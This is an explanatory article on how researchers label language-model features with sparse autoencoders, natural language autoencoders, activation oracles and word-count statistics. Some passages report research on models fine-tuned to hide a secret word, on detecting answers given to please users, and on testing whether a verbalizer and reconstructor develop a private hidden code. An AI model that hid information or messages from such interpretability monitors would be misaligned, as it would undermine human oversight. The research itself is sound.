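# Labelling a neural network's internal features by summarising generated descriptions

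## What is a feature, and what does it mean to label one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it computes a very large number of intermediate quantities to make each prediction. Some of these rise and fall with things a person can recognise. For example, one is high when the text is in Korean, and another is high when the sentence is about coffee. Researchers call such a quantity a feature. Features don't come with names, so labelling one means finding a short phrase that accurately describes how it behaves inside the network, which is harder to establish than it sounds. One method has a language model describe many cases in which the feature is active, then summarises those descriptions in a few words. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations as well as their outputs.

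### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one list of numbers for each token position. That list is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to the list from the layer before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

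$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP term (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) transforms what is already there. So the activation at the word "bank" can depend on whether the earlier words concerned a river or a loan.

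The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit, or neuron, which contributes one number to such a list. One could collect the passages where that number is high and look for what they share, but often they share nothing obvious. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

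The leading explanation for why a single neuron often responds to unrelated features is superposition. Each activation contains a limited number of values, but the network may need to represent far more features than that. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction, a weighted combination of the values, with the directions nearly at right angles to one another. This works fairly well because only a few features are present in any one text. Each neuron then takes part in many directions, so it responds to many features.

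Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but must split its probability equally among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both. Whatever the cause of polysemanticity, single neurons are often poor units to label.

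### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers therefore mostly label directions. A direction is a vector $d$ with the same number of entries as the activation $x$, and the dot product $d \cdot x$ measures roughly how much of $d$ is in $x$. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

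The most common tool for finding directions without deciding in advance what to look for is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that takes in an activation and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the encoder computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

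Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The full list of strengths is the sparse code, "sparse" because nearly all of its entries are zero for any given input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. It is what the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that feature is active, in proportion to the feature's strength. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

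$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The squared term penalises bad reconstructions and the other term penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. There is a loophole: the SAE could make every strength tiny and every decoder direction long, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. Fixing the length of each $d_i$ at one closes it. (Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest strengths.)

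Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer with 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activations to train dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and examined a 4,096-feature dictionary most closely.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes an SAE feature in terms of reading and writing. The encoder weights determine which activations switch the feature on (reading), and the decoder direction determines what it contributes once it is on (writing). The equations don't require the two to concern the same subject.

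The word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists linear directions, SAE dictionary elements and parts of circuits among them, and notes that the SAE sense now dominates. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) keeps "feature" for a concept the model really operates on, and calls the learned SAE direction a "latent", which may or may not encode such a concept. For labelling, it is enough to define a feature as a direction in activation space, or a single unit, whose strength can be measured on any input. This definition leaves open whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, a question on which Bricken and colleagues took no side.

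### Labelling from top activating examples

Training an SAE yields thousands or millions of numbered features. The usual way to name one is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature activates most strongly, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. The automated form of this method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly.

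The labelling method has changed less than the models. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of SAE features over 10 million tokens of text. To label each feature, they showed 40 activating examples to the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Each example was 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. They put the cost at 200 dollars per million features.

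The explainer's label depends partly on the feature and partly on which examples the explainer is shown. When Paulo and colleagues used only the examples that activated a feature most strongly, the labels tended to be concise and specific but missed much of what else activated it. When they drew examples evenly from across the range of activation strengths, the labels could be too broad to be informative.

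### Labelling from generated descriptions

The alternative puts a layer of generated text between the examples and the label:

1. Choose token positions where the feature is active.
2. Generate a description for each one.
3. Aggregate the descriptions into one label, by counting words, by computing similarity or correlation scores, or by asking a language model for a summary.
4. Test the label on cases that played no part in making it.

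Suppose a feature is active at 200 positions, and a model writes a one-sentence description of each. As a control, the same model writes 200 descriptions of positions where the feature is inactive. If "café" or "espresso" appears in 120 of the first set and only 3 of the second, "coffee" is a reasonable first guess at a label.

The generated text can come from three places, and they do not give the same kind of evidence.

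A model can caption or summarise the input. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise snippets of text up to a given token, though they wanted the summaries for training, not for labelling features. Such a summariser has no access to the activation, so the feature affects the result only through the choice of which positions to summarise.

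A verbalizer works from the network's internal state instead. It is a language model trained to take in an activation and write text about it. Natural language autoencoders, the subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, contain a verbalizer. An activation usually has many features active at once, so a description of it may concern any of them. The description may also contain false claims, called confabulations. For example, for a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

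The third source is the model's own output under steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. When they strengthened a feature in layer 18 automatically labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", it wrote about coffee. Such text is a sample of the feature's effects rather than a description of the feature, so a label has to come from what many samples share.

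### What a label can claim

A label as short as "coffee" leaves unclear what its author is claiming about the feature. The author might mean that the feature is active on text about coffee and not on other text, which is a claim about inputs. They might mean that strengthening the feature pushes the model towards writing about coffee, which is a claim about outputs. Or they might be making the stronger claim that the feature is how the model represents coffee.

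In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the claim about inputs exact. They read a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" as the claim that the neuron is active on all strings that fit the phrase and no others. They then checked 300 of Bills and colleagues' labels, taken from the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fitted the label, and the label covered 50% of the strings on which the neuron was active.

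Testing the claim about outputs needs a different experiment. For a neuron with a label about years, Huang and colleagues' method gives the model a prompt of the form "The year after Y is" and replaces the neuron's value with its value from a different prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match. Across the labels they tested this way, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. OpenAI had already illustrated the problem with a simpler case. A neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and a list of activating examples would look the same either way.

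The inputs that activate a feature sometimes differ in topic from the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war in the output. The two are related, as in trade wars and bidding wars, but neither "business competition" nor "war" would be a complete label. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

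Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared two labels for each of 100 SAE features in Google's Gemma 2. One label came from the examples that activated the feature most, and the other from the vocabulary items that its decoder direction most promotes or suppresses.

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
| --- | --- |
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% |
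| Output label is the more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The comparison included only labels that had passed separate tests on both inputs and outputs, so agreement across features in general could well be lower.

"Represents" is the hardest claim to define. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property: the activation carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activation can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 but leaves out the last condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain why a system succeeds or fails.

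The dispute has practical consequences for labelling. Suppose a feature labelled "French text" is active on a passage of Catalan. The label is then wrong as a claim about inputs, but it may still be right as a claim about representation, because the model may have mistaken the Catalan for French. Ronge and colleagues settle for a working rule without the third condition: the feature must reliably become active when the concept is in the input, and changing the feature must change the concept in the output. Even by this weaker standard, summaries of inputs can't establish on their own that a feature represents anything, because they contain no evidence about outputs.

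A label can also be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it makes sense to a person who looks at the examples behind it, and faithful if it is true of what the feature responds to or does in the model. Ronge and colleagues found a second coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B, in layer 29, with the automatic label "references to coffee". This is almost the same label as the layer 18 feature's, but that feature was active on coffee terms in German and Japanese as well as English. The layer 29 feature was active on the token "coff", in both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When they gave the model the opening "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", it continued with a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the layer 29 feature, the model avoided that word and used others, such as "casket".

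Generating more descriptions would not necessarily catch the mistake. If coffee passages outnumber coffin passages where the layer 29 feature is active, most descriptions of those passages will mention coffee, and counting or summarising them will give "coffee" again. Control descriptions wouldn't help much either, since coffee would be more common where the feature is active than where it is not. To separate the two readings, somebody has to choose a test text for the purpose, such as one about a funeral.

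## How does a model turn an activation into a text description?

Captioning a text or sampling what a model writes under steering takes only an ordinary language model. Describing an activation is harder, because the input is a list of several thousand numbers and nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train on. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without correct descriptions by using two models. A verbalizer turns the activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents this test as a substitute for checking descriptions directly, which would require already knowing what the activation encodes.

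### From activation to text and back

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The verbalizer and the reconstructor start out as copies of it and change during training. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, a single round trip goes like this:

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers record its activation $h$ at one token position and one layer $\ell$. For the Claude models this layer was usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
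2. They rescale $h$ to length one, then multiply it by a constant $\alpha$.
3. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for four or five snippets of text that describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder. Normally the network would look up that token's embedding, the list of numbers with which a token enters the first layer. The scaled activation goes in its place.
4. The verbalizer writes a description, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. A second run on the same activation therefore gives a different description.
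5. The reconstructor, which has no layers beyond $\ell$, processes the description inside another fixed prompt. A learned matrix and a learned constant vector convert its activation at the last token into $\hat{h}$, an estimate of $h$.

The verbalizer never receives the text the target was processing. Whatever it writes about that text comes from $h$ or from guesswork based on its general knowledge of language.

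The value of $\alpha$ matters. The first layer doesn't normally receive activations from deep in the network, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large $\alpha$ helps such an activation pass through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. As a rule of thumb, they set $\alpha$ to the 75th percentile of activation lengths at layer $\ell$. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead describes a small trained network, called an adapter, that converts each activation into several artificial token embeddings. With a separate adapter for each target model, a model from one family can describe activations from another.

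### What the training rewards

Write $V$ for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for a description. Training minimises the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

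where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be from always guessing the average.

FVE is stricter than it may look because it excludes what all activations have in common. Since every $h$ has length one, the denominator equals $1 - \|\bar{h}\|^2$. If the average activation has length 0.8, guessing it every time gives an error of 0.36, so an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to an error of about 0.11. If the reconstruction also has length one, its cosine similarity with the original is about 0.95, compared with 0.8 for always guessing the direction of the average.

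Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer is harder to train because its output is a sequence of discrete words, which gradients can't pass through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, with $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$ as the reward. For their open models they used GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation, scores each one, and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 500 training steps, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, or about a million descriptions in total.

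This objective doesn't require $z$ to be true, or even to be English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library call number identifies a book without describing its contents.

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by shuffling the order of the points in a description, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French. If the information were hidden in odd word choices, FVE should have fallen sharply. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

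They also tested whether changing the words has the expected effect on the target. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit references to mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. With enough strength, Claude stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the reconstructor maps words to directions that affect the target, but weaker evidence that the original description was right. Šekrst and Geld point out about a similar experiment that the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding to it as it would to a prompt.

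### The warm start

Unmodified copies of the target model make a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received a deep activation in place of a token embedding and writes nonsense. In some early runs that started this way, FVE rose while the text became garbled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and record the target model's activation at each snippet's final token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarises each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

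The term "summary" is slightly inaccurate, because the researchers prompt Claude to imagine a language model reading the snippet and to list the four or five features that model would use to predict what comes next, most important first. The last item must describe the very end of the text. The researchers say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and acknowledge that it introduces unknown biases. Claude sees the text but not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning to predict what Claude would write about a text the verbalizer can't see.

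The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with gains roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports similar numbers from an independent run on a larger open model. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports a similar final score for a smaller NLA released with the original work.

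| Target model | FVE when reinforcement learning starts | FVE at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | typically 0.3–0.4 | 0.6–0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not given | 0.75 |

These scores come from different texts and layers, so they don't rank the models.

### Why descriptions sound alike

Claude's warm-start summaries use short paragraphs and bold topic headings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that this style persists through reinforcement learning. One reason is a training penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld note that the warm start and this penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, since the reconstruction objective doesn't.

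The released NLA for Gemma 3 12B shows how strong the resulting template is. An independent experimenter used it to describe 40,000 random token positions, half in web-style text and half in chats. Almost all the descriptions that the experimenter read had the same three parts:

- The opening names the kind of document, then a colon, then what it is about.
- The middle quotes some of the surrounding text and comments on it.
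- The ending describes the current token and what is likely to follow it.

In chats, 80% of the descriptions began with the word "Structured", compared with 7% elsewhere. The descriptions' template matches the warm-start prompt for the open models, which asks for two or three features, with the end of the text described last.

The experimenter then deleted parts of the descriptions and measured the reconstruction error again. Deleting the first two paragraphs made little difference, but deleting the last one made the error much larger. Positions at whole words were also easier to reconstruct than positions at spaces or punctuation marks. The experimenter thinks this is because a word like "rhythmic" is already a good clue to what the model is computing there, whereas a space could occur in almost any context. So a decent FVE may depend heavily on naming the current token correctly, and training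 puts much less pressure on the content of the first two paragraphs.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes experiments on Qwen2.5 7B that changed only the warm-start text. In the first, each of Claude's summaries ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence, and reinforcement learning then removed it from every description within 100 of about 780 steps. The experimenters attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since a sentence that never varies uses up space without helping the reconstructor. Praise of Carthage mixed into the summaries disappeared a little more slowly. It was in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

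In another experiment, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Claude mostly complied, although it nearly always quoted the final word correctly. The NLA warm-started on these summaries ended with an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one, and almost everything it wrote was still false. A third NLA, whose warm start kept only the last paragraph of each summary, reached 0.67. A quick follow-up used a warm start that taught the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of describing it. Its output looked nothing like the usual template, but it also reached 0.67, about the same as a normally prepared NLA trained alongside it.

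Reinforcement learning removes material that is plainly useless for reconstruction, but it does little to move the model from one workable format to another, so the warm start determines the format.

Many of the words that descriptions share therefore appear whatever the activation was. "Final token" could easily be the most common phrase in 200 descriptions of a coffee feature. Comparing them with control descriptions removes such phrases if they are equally common in both sets, but the comparison can fail when the two sets come from different kinds of text. Suppose a feature is active mostly in chats, so that 90% of the active positions and 10% of the control positions come from chats. Given the 80% and 7% figures, about 73% of the active descriptions will begin with "Structured", compared with 14% of the controls. The word will look like an excellent label, although it reflects only that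 the feature is more active in chats. Taking the controls from the same mix of text would fix this.

The fixed order of the paragraphs could be useful, though. For example, the "coff" feature in Llama 3.1 8B would be easy to mislabel from the opening paragraphs, which give the topic, but the final paragraph quotes the token itself. Aggregating the paragraphs separately might help distinguish features for topics from features for parts of words.

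### One description, many features

The verbalizer receives only the sum of the features active at a position, roughly $\sum_i f_i d_i$ plus a constant, and this input doesn't indicate which feature a researcher wants to label.

At the full stop ending a German café review, features for German, reviews, coffee and the ends of sentences might all be active. A three-part description could mention the German, the review and the full stop, but leave out the coffee.

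Whether a description mentions a feature depends partly on the feature's strength. If the decoder directions have length one and are nearly at right angles, leaving feature $i$ out of the reconstruction adds at most about $f_i^2$ to the squared error. Mentioning a weak feature therefore earns the verbalizer very little reward, even if the feature has a large effect on what the model does next. The warm start adds another bias, because Claude was asked for whatever matters most in predicting the next token, so a feature that the model uses for something further ahead may be less likely to appear.

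As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, there is also no way to tell which part of an activation led the verbalizer to write a given phrase, and the verbalizer might be inferring things the activation doesn't encode. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a different labelling method, giving a verbalizer a single decoder direction instead of an activation that mixes several features.

This is the main reason to use many descriptions for one feature. The German and the reviews will be absent from most other positions where the coffee feature is active, so they should become less prominent as more descriptions are added, but anything that regularly accompanies the feature will remain prominent.

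### What it costs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the Gemma 3 27B NLA took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each. That is 576 GPU-hours, excluding the warm start. The trained NLA works only for that model or its close relatives, and only at one layer.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Labelling one feature from 200 active positions and 200 controls would take about 200,000 generated tokens. By comparison, the explainer model in Paulo and colleagues' method reads 1,280 tokens of examples and writes one label.

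The gap is smaller than these figures suggest when labelling a whole dictionary, because many features are active at each position and one description can be reused for all of them. Describing 40,000 positions once would take about 20 million tokens at the same rate, and those descriptions could be used to label every feature that is active often enough among them. Rare features would still need descriptions from additional positions where they are active.

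### Asking questions instead

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that takes an activation and a question, and answers the question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. Some examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, and others were yes/no questions, such as whether a text was positive. In the largest group, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation's position.

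Their oracles don't replace a token embedding. The prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, and after the network's second layer the oracle adds the activation $v$ to its own activation $g$ at that placeholder:

$$g' = g + \|g\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the two parts equal length, so the same oracle can take activations from different layers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that every oracle with NLA-style replacement did significantly worse on Qwen3-8B than those using this formula, although they ran no formal comparison.

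Oracles take much less compute to train. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Oracles can also find information that isn't in the text. In a test on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

To label a feature, one could ask an oracle "What is this text about?" at every position where the feature is active and get short answers that are easy to count. But a question often contains a hint about its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of asking whether the model represents the user as Russian. The oracle can say yes because the question made that answer plausible, without using the activation. An NLA description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. They also found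 that simple rewordings of a question changed their own oracles' scores by as much as ten percentage points in either direction.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, measured the effect more directly. They gave Qwen3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, like "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing any information at those points. The oracle answered yes 59% of the time when the problem was complete and 78% of the time when the fact was missing, but it never identified the missing fact. They then inserted the exact phrases from the complete problems into the model's reasoning about the incomplete ones, so that only the context differed. The oracle's answer was the same in 53 of 54 cases.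 Most of its answers seem to have come from the question and the nearby words.

The bias can also go the other way. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the activation. On one test, detecting whether a model was giving an answer to please the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as chance. The activations still contained information that the default answer hid. The probability the oracle gave to "Yes" relative to "No" separated the two kinds of case quite well, with an AUC of 0.83 (the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one).

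More answers don't remove this kind of error, because the same question gives the same hint every time. Asking "Which drink is this text about?" at 200 positions could produce a convincing majority for coffee even if the feature has nothing to do with drinks. Asking the same question at control positions gives a baseline, and only the difference from that baseline is evidence about the feature. Another option is to write out the activation's content without reference to any question, which is the first stage of the two-stage method that *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes.

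## How do word counts turn many descriptions into one label?

Counting the words in a set of descriptions is the most transparent way to reduce them to a label, because anyone can repeat the count to check it. But there are several ways to choose which word becomes the label, and they often give different results.

Take an invented example. A feature is active at 200 positions, and a verbalizer describes each one. It also writes 200 control descriptions at positions where the feature is inactive. Three words stand out:

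| Word | Active descriptions containing it | Controls containing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| final | 196 | 194 |
| market | 60 | 12 |
| Redbubble (an online shop) | 9 | 0 |

The table counts how many descriptions contain each word, so a description that repeats "market" five times adds only one to that word's total. Otherwise, a few repetitive descriptions could determine the label.

### Raw counts and thresholds

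The simplest rule picks the word with the largest count $a_w$ among the active descriptions. Here that word is "final", which is useless as a label because NLA descriptions nearly always comment on the final token. Lists of stop words (words too common to be informative, like "the" and "of") don't solve this, since "final" is an ordinary content word. An analyst could add "final" to the list by hand, but then a feature for final exams could never get the right label.

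A frequency threshold keeps every word that appears in more than a share $t$ of the $n_A$ active descriptions:

$$\frac{a_w}{n_A} > t$$

The rule keeps "final" and "market" with $t = 0.25$, but only "final" with $t = 0.5$. No threshold keeps "market" and drops "final".

In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) used a threshold to label neurons in BERT, an early language model. Two open models generated descriptors for Amazon reviews, which the researchers merged into 26 broad ones, such as "Price" and "Durability". One of the models then answered yes or no to whether each descriptor applied to each review. For each neuron, the researchers took the 1% of reviews that activated it most and kept the descriptors whose frequency in those reviews exceeded the threshold.

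They had the "final" problem too. "Positive", "Product Quality" and "User Experience" applied to more than 80% of neurons, so they deleted all three by hand.

Across ten neurons, 75% of the top two descriptors were correct, and on average those two included half of the correct descriptors. But a descriptor counted as correct if ChatGPT had found it common in the same top reviews, so one that fits most reviews would pass whatever the neuron did. The researchers also labelled the neurons separately on two halves of the data. At a threshold of 0.35, the two sets of descriptors overlapped by 95%, which the researchers took as a sign that the descriptors weren't spurious. But in the invented example, "final" would also come first in both halves.

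### Comparing with the controls

One fix is to subtract the control share from the active share. "Final" then scores 1 percentage point, "Redbubble" 4.5 and "market" 24. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) starts from a known concept instead and uses the same statistic to find features for it. It ranks 131,072 SAE features by how much more often each is active on slang than on literal uses of words.

Subtraction treats a rise from 40% to 50% like a rise from 0% to 10%, although the second is usually more distinctive. Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a word are the number of descriptions that contain it divided by the number that don't. If $c_w$ of the $n_C$ controls contain the word, the score is

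$$L_w = \ln\frac{a_w + 0.5}{n_A - a_w + 0.5} - \ln\frac{c_w + 0.5}{n_C - c_w + 0.5}$$

Without the added 0.5, a word absent from the controls would have an infinite score. "Market" scores 1.87, so its odds are about 6.5 times as high in the active descriptions. "Redbubble" has the highest score, 2.99, so its odds are about 20 times as high.

The size of the lead "Redbubble" has over "market" depends heavily on the 0.5 added to each cell. Adding 0.1 instead would raise the score for "Redbubble" to 4.56, and adding 1 would lower it to 2.35, while the score for "market" would stay between 1.84 and 1.90. The "Redbubble" score is this sensitive to an arbitrary constant because it rests on very little data.

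Dividing by the standard error, an estimate of how much the score would vary between samples, takes this into account:

$$z_w = \frac{L_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a_w + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{n_A - a_w + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{c_w + 0.5} + \dfrac{1}{n_C - c_w + 0.5}}}$$

The zero count for "Redbubble" in the controls contributes $1/0.5 = 2$ under the square root, far more than the other terms combined. Its standard error is therefore 1.45, compared with 0.33 for "market". The standardised scores are 5.7 for "market", 2.1 for "Redbubble" and 0.6 for "final", so "market" ranks first.

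A word count tests thousands of words, so a score of 2.1 for "Redbubble" is less convincing than it would be if that were the only word tested. A word that appears in nine of the 400 descriptions has about a 1 in 500 chance of appearing only in the active set by luck, so about two in every 1,000 such words would do so.

The standard error also assumes that the descriptions are independent. If all nine mentions of Redbubble come from one product page, they are closer to one observation than to nine. Taking at most one position from each document would largely solve this. *A Universal Vibe?* has a mild form of the problem because it counts each piece of a word as a separate observation, so a word that splits into several pieces counts several times.

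A minimum count is a cruder defence against rare items. For a separate analysis of how well individual features detect slang, *A Universal Vibe?* keeps only features that are active on at least 5% of slang tokens and at least ten times overall. Equivalent limits on words would each exclude "Redbubble". By contrast, *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, deliberately keeps rare cases. A feature qualifies if the models' median probabilities differ by more than 0.1 or their log-probabilities differ by more than 1. That is sensible for listing candidates, but it would keep both "market" and "Redbubble" without choosing between them.

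"Standardised" can also refer to a different calculation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares feature activations in one pool of texts with those in two others. It divides each set of differences by their spread across all features, then averages the two results. The feature with the largest raw difference did not rank first on this average. The division puts the two comparisons on a common scale but doesn't penalise features for having little data, so doing the same for words wouldn't protect against "Redbubble".

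### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more common a word is in the active descriptions than in all the descriptions together:

$$\text{PMI}(w) = \ln\frac{p(w \mid \text{active})}{p(w)}$$

The score for "market" is $\ln(0.30/0.18) = 0.51$. For "Redbubble" it is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the highest possible when half of the descriptions are active. Any word that never appears in the controls also scores 0.69, even a misspelling that occurs once.

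Two common adjustments to PMI favour words with more evidence, and both select "market" as the label. One multiplies PMI by $p(w \mid \text{active})$. The other divides it by $-\ln p(w, \text{active})$, where $p(w, \text{active})$ is the share of all descriptions that are active and contain the word. Gerlof Bouma proposed this second adjustment in 2009, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites it.

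| Score | final | market | Redbubble | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw count | 196 | 60 | 9 | final |
| Difference in shares | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.045 | market |
| Log-odds | 0.38 | 1.87 | 2.99 | Redbubble |
| Standardised log-odds | 0.6 | 5.7 | 2.1 | market |
| PMI | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.69 | Redbubble |
| PMI × active share | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | market |
| Normalised PMI | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.18 | market |

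An influential use of PMI for labelling is MILAN, a method for neurons in image networks that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and searches for a description $d$ that maximises

$$\ln p(d \mid E) - \lambda \ln p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of images. A captioning model estimates the first probability and a small language model estimates the second. Both learned from 60,000 human descriptions of what such sets of images have in common. With $\lambda = 1$ the formula is ordinary PMI, but this produced clumsy text because it penalises common words like "the", which a fluent phrase needs. The researchers therefore set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and applied the formula only to descriptions that the captioning model already considered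 likely.

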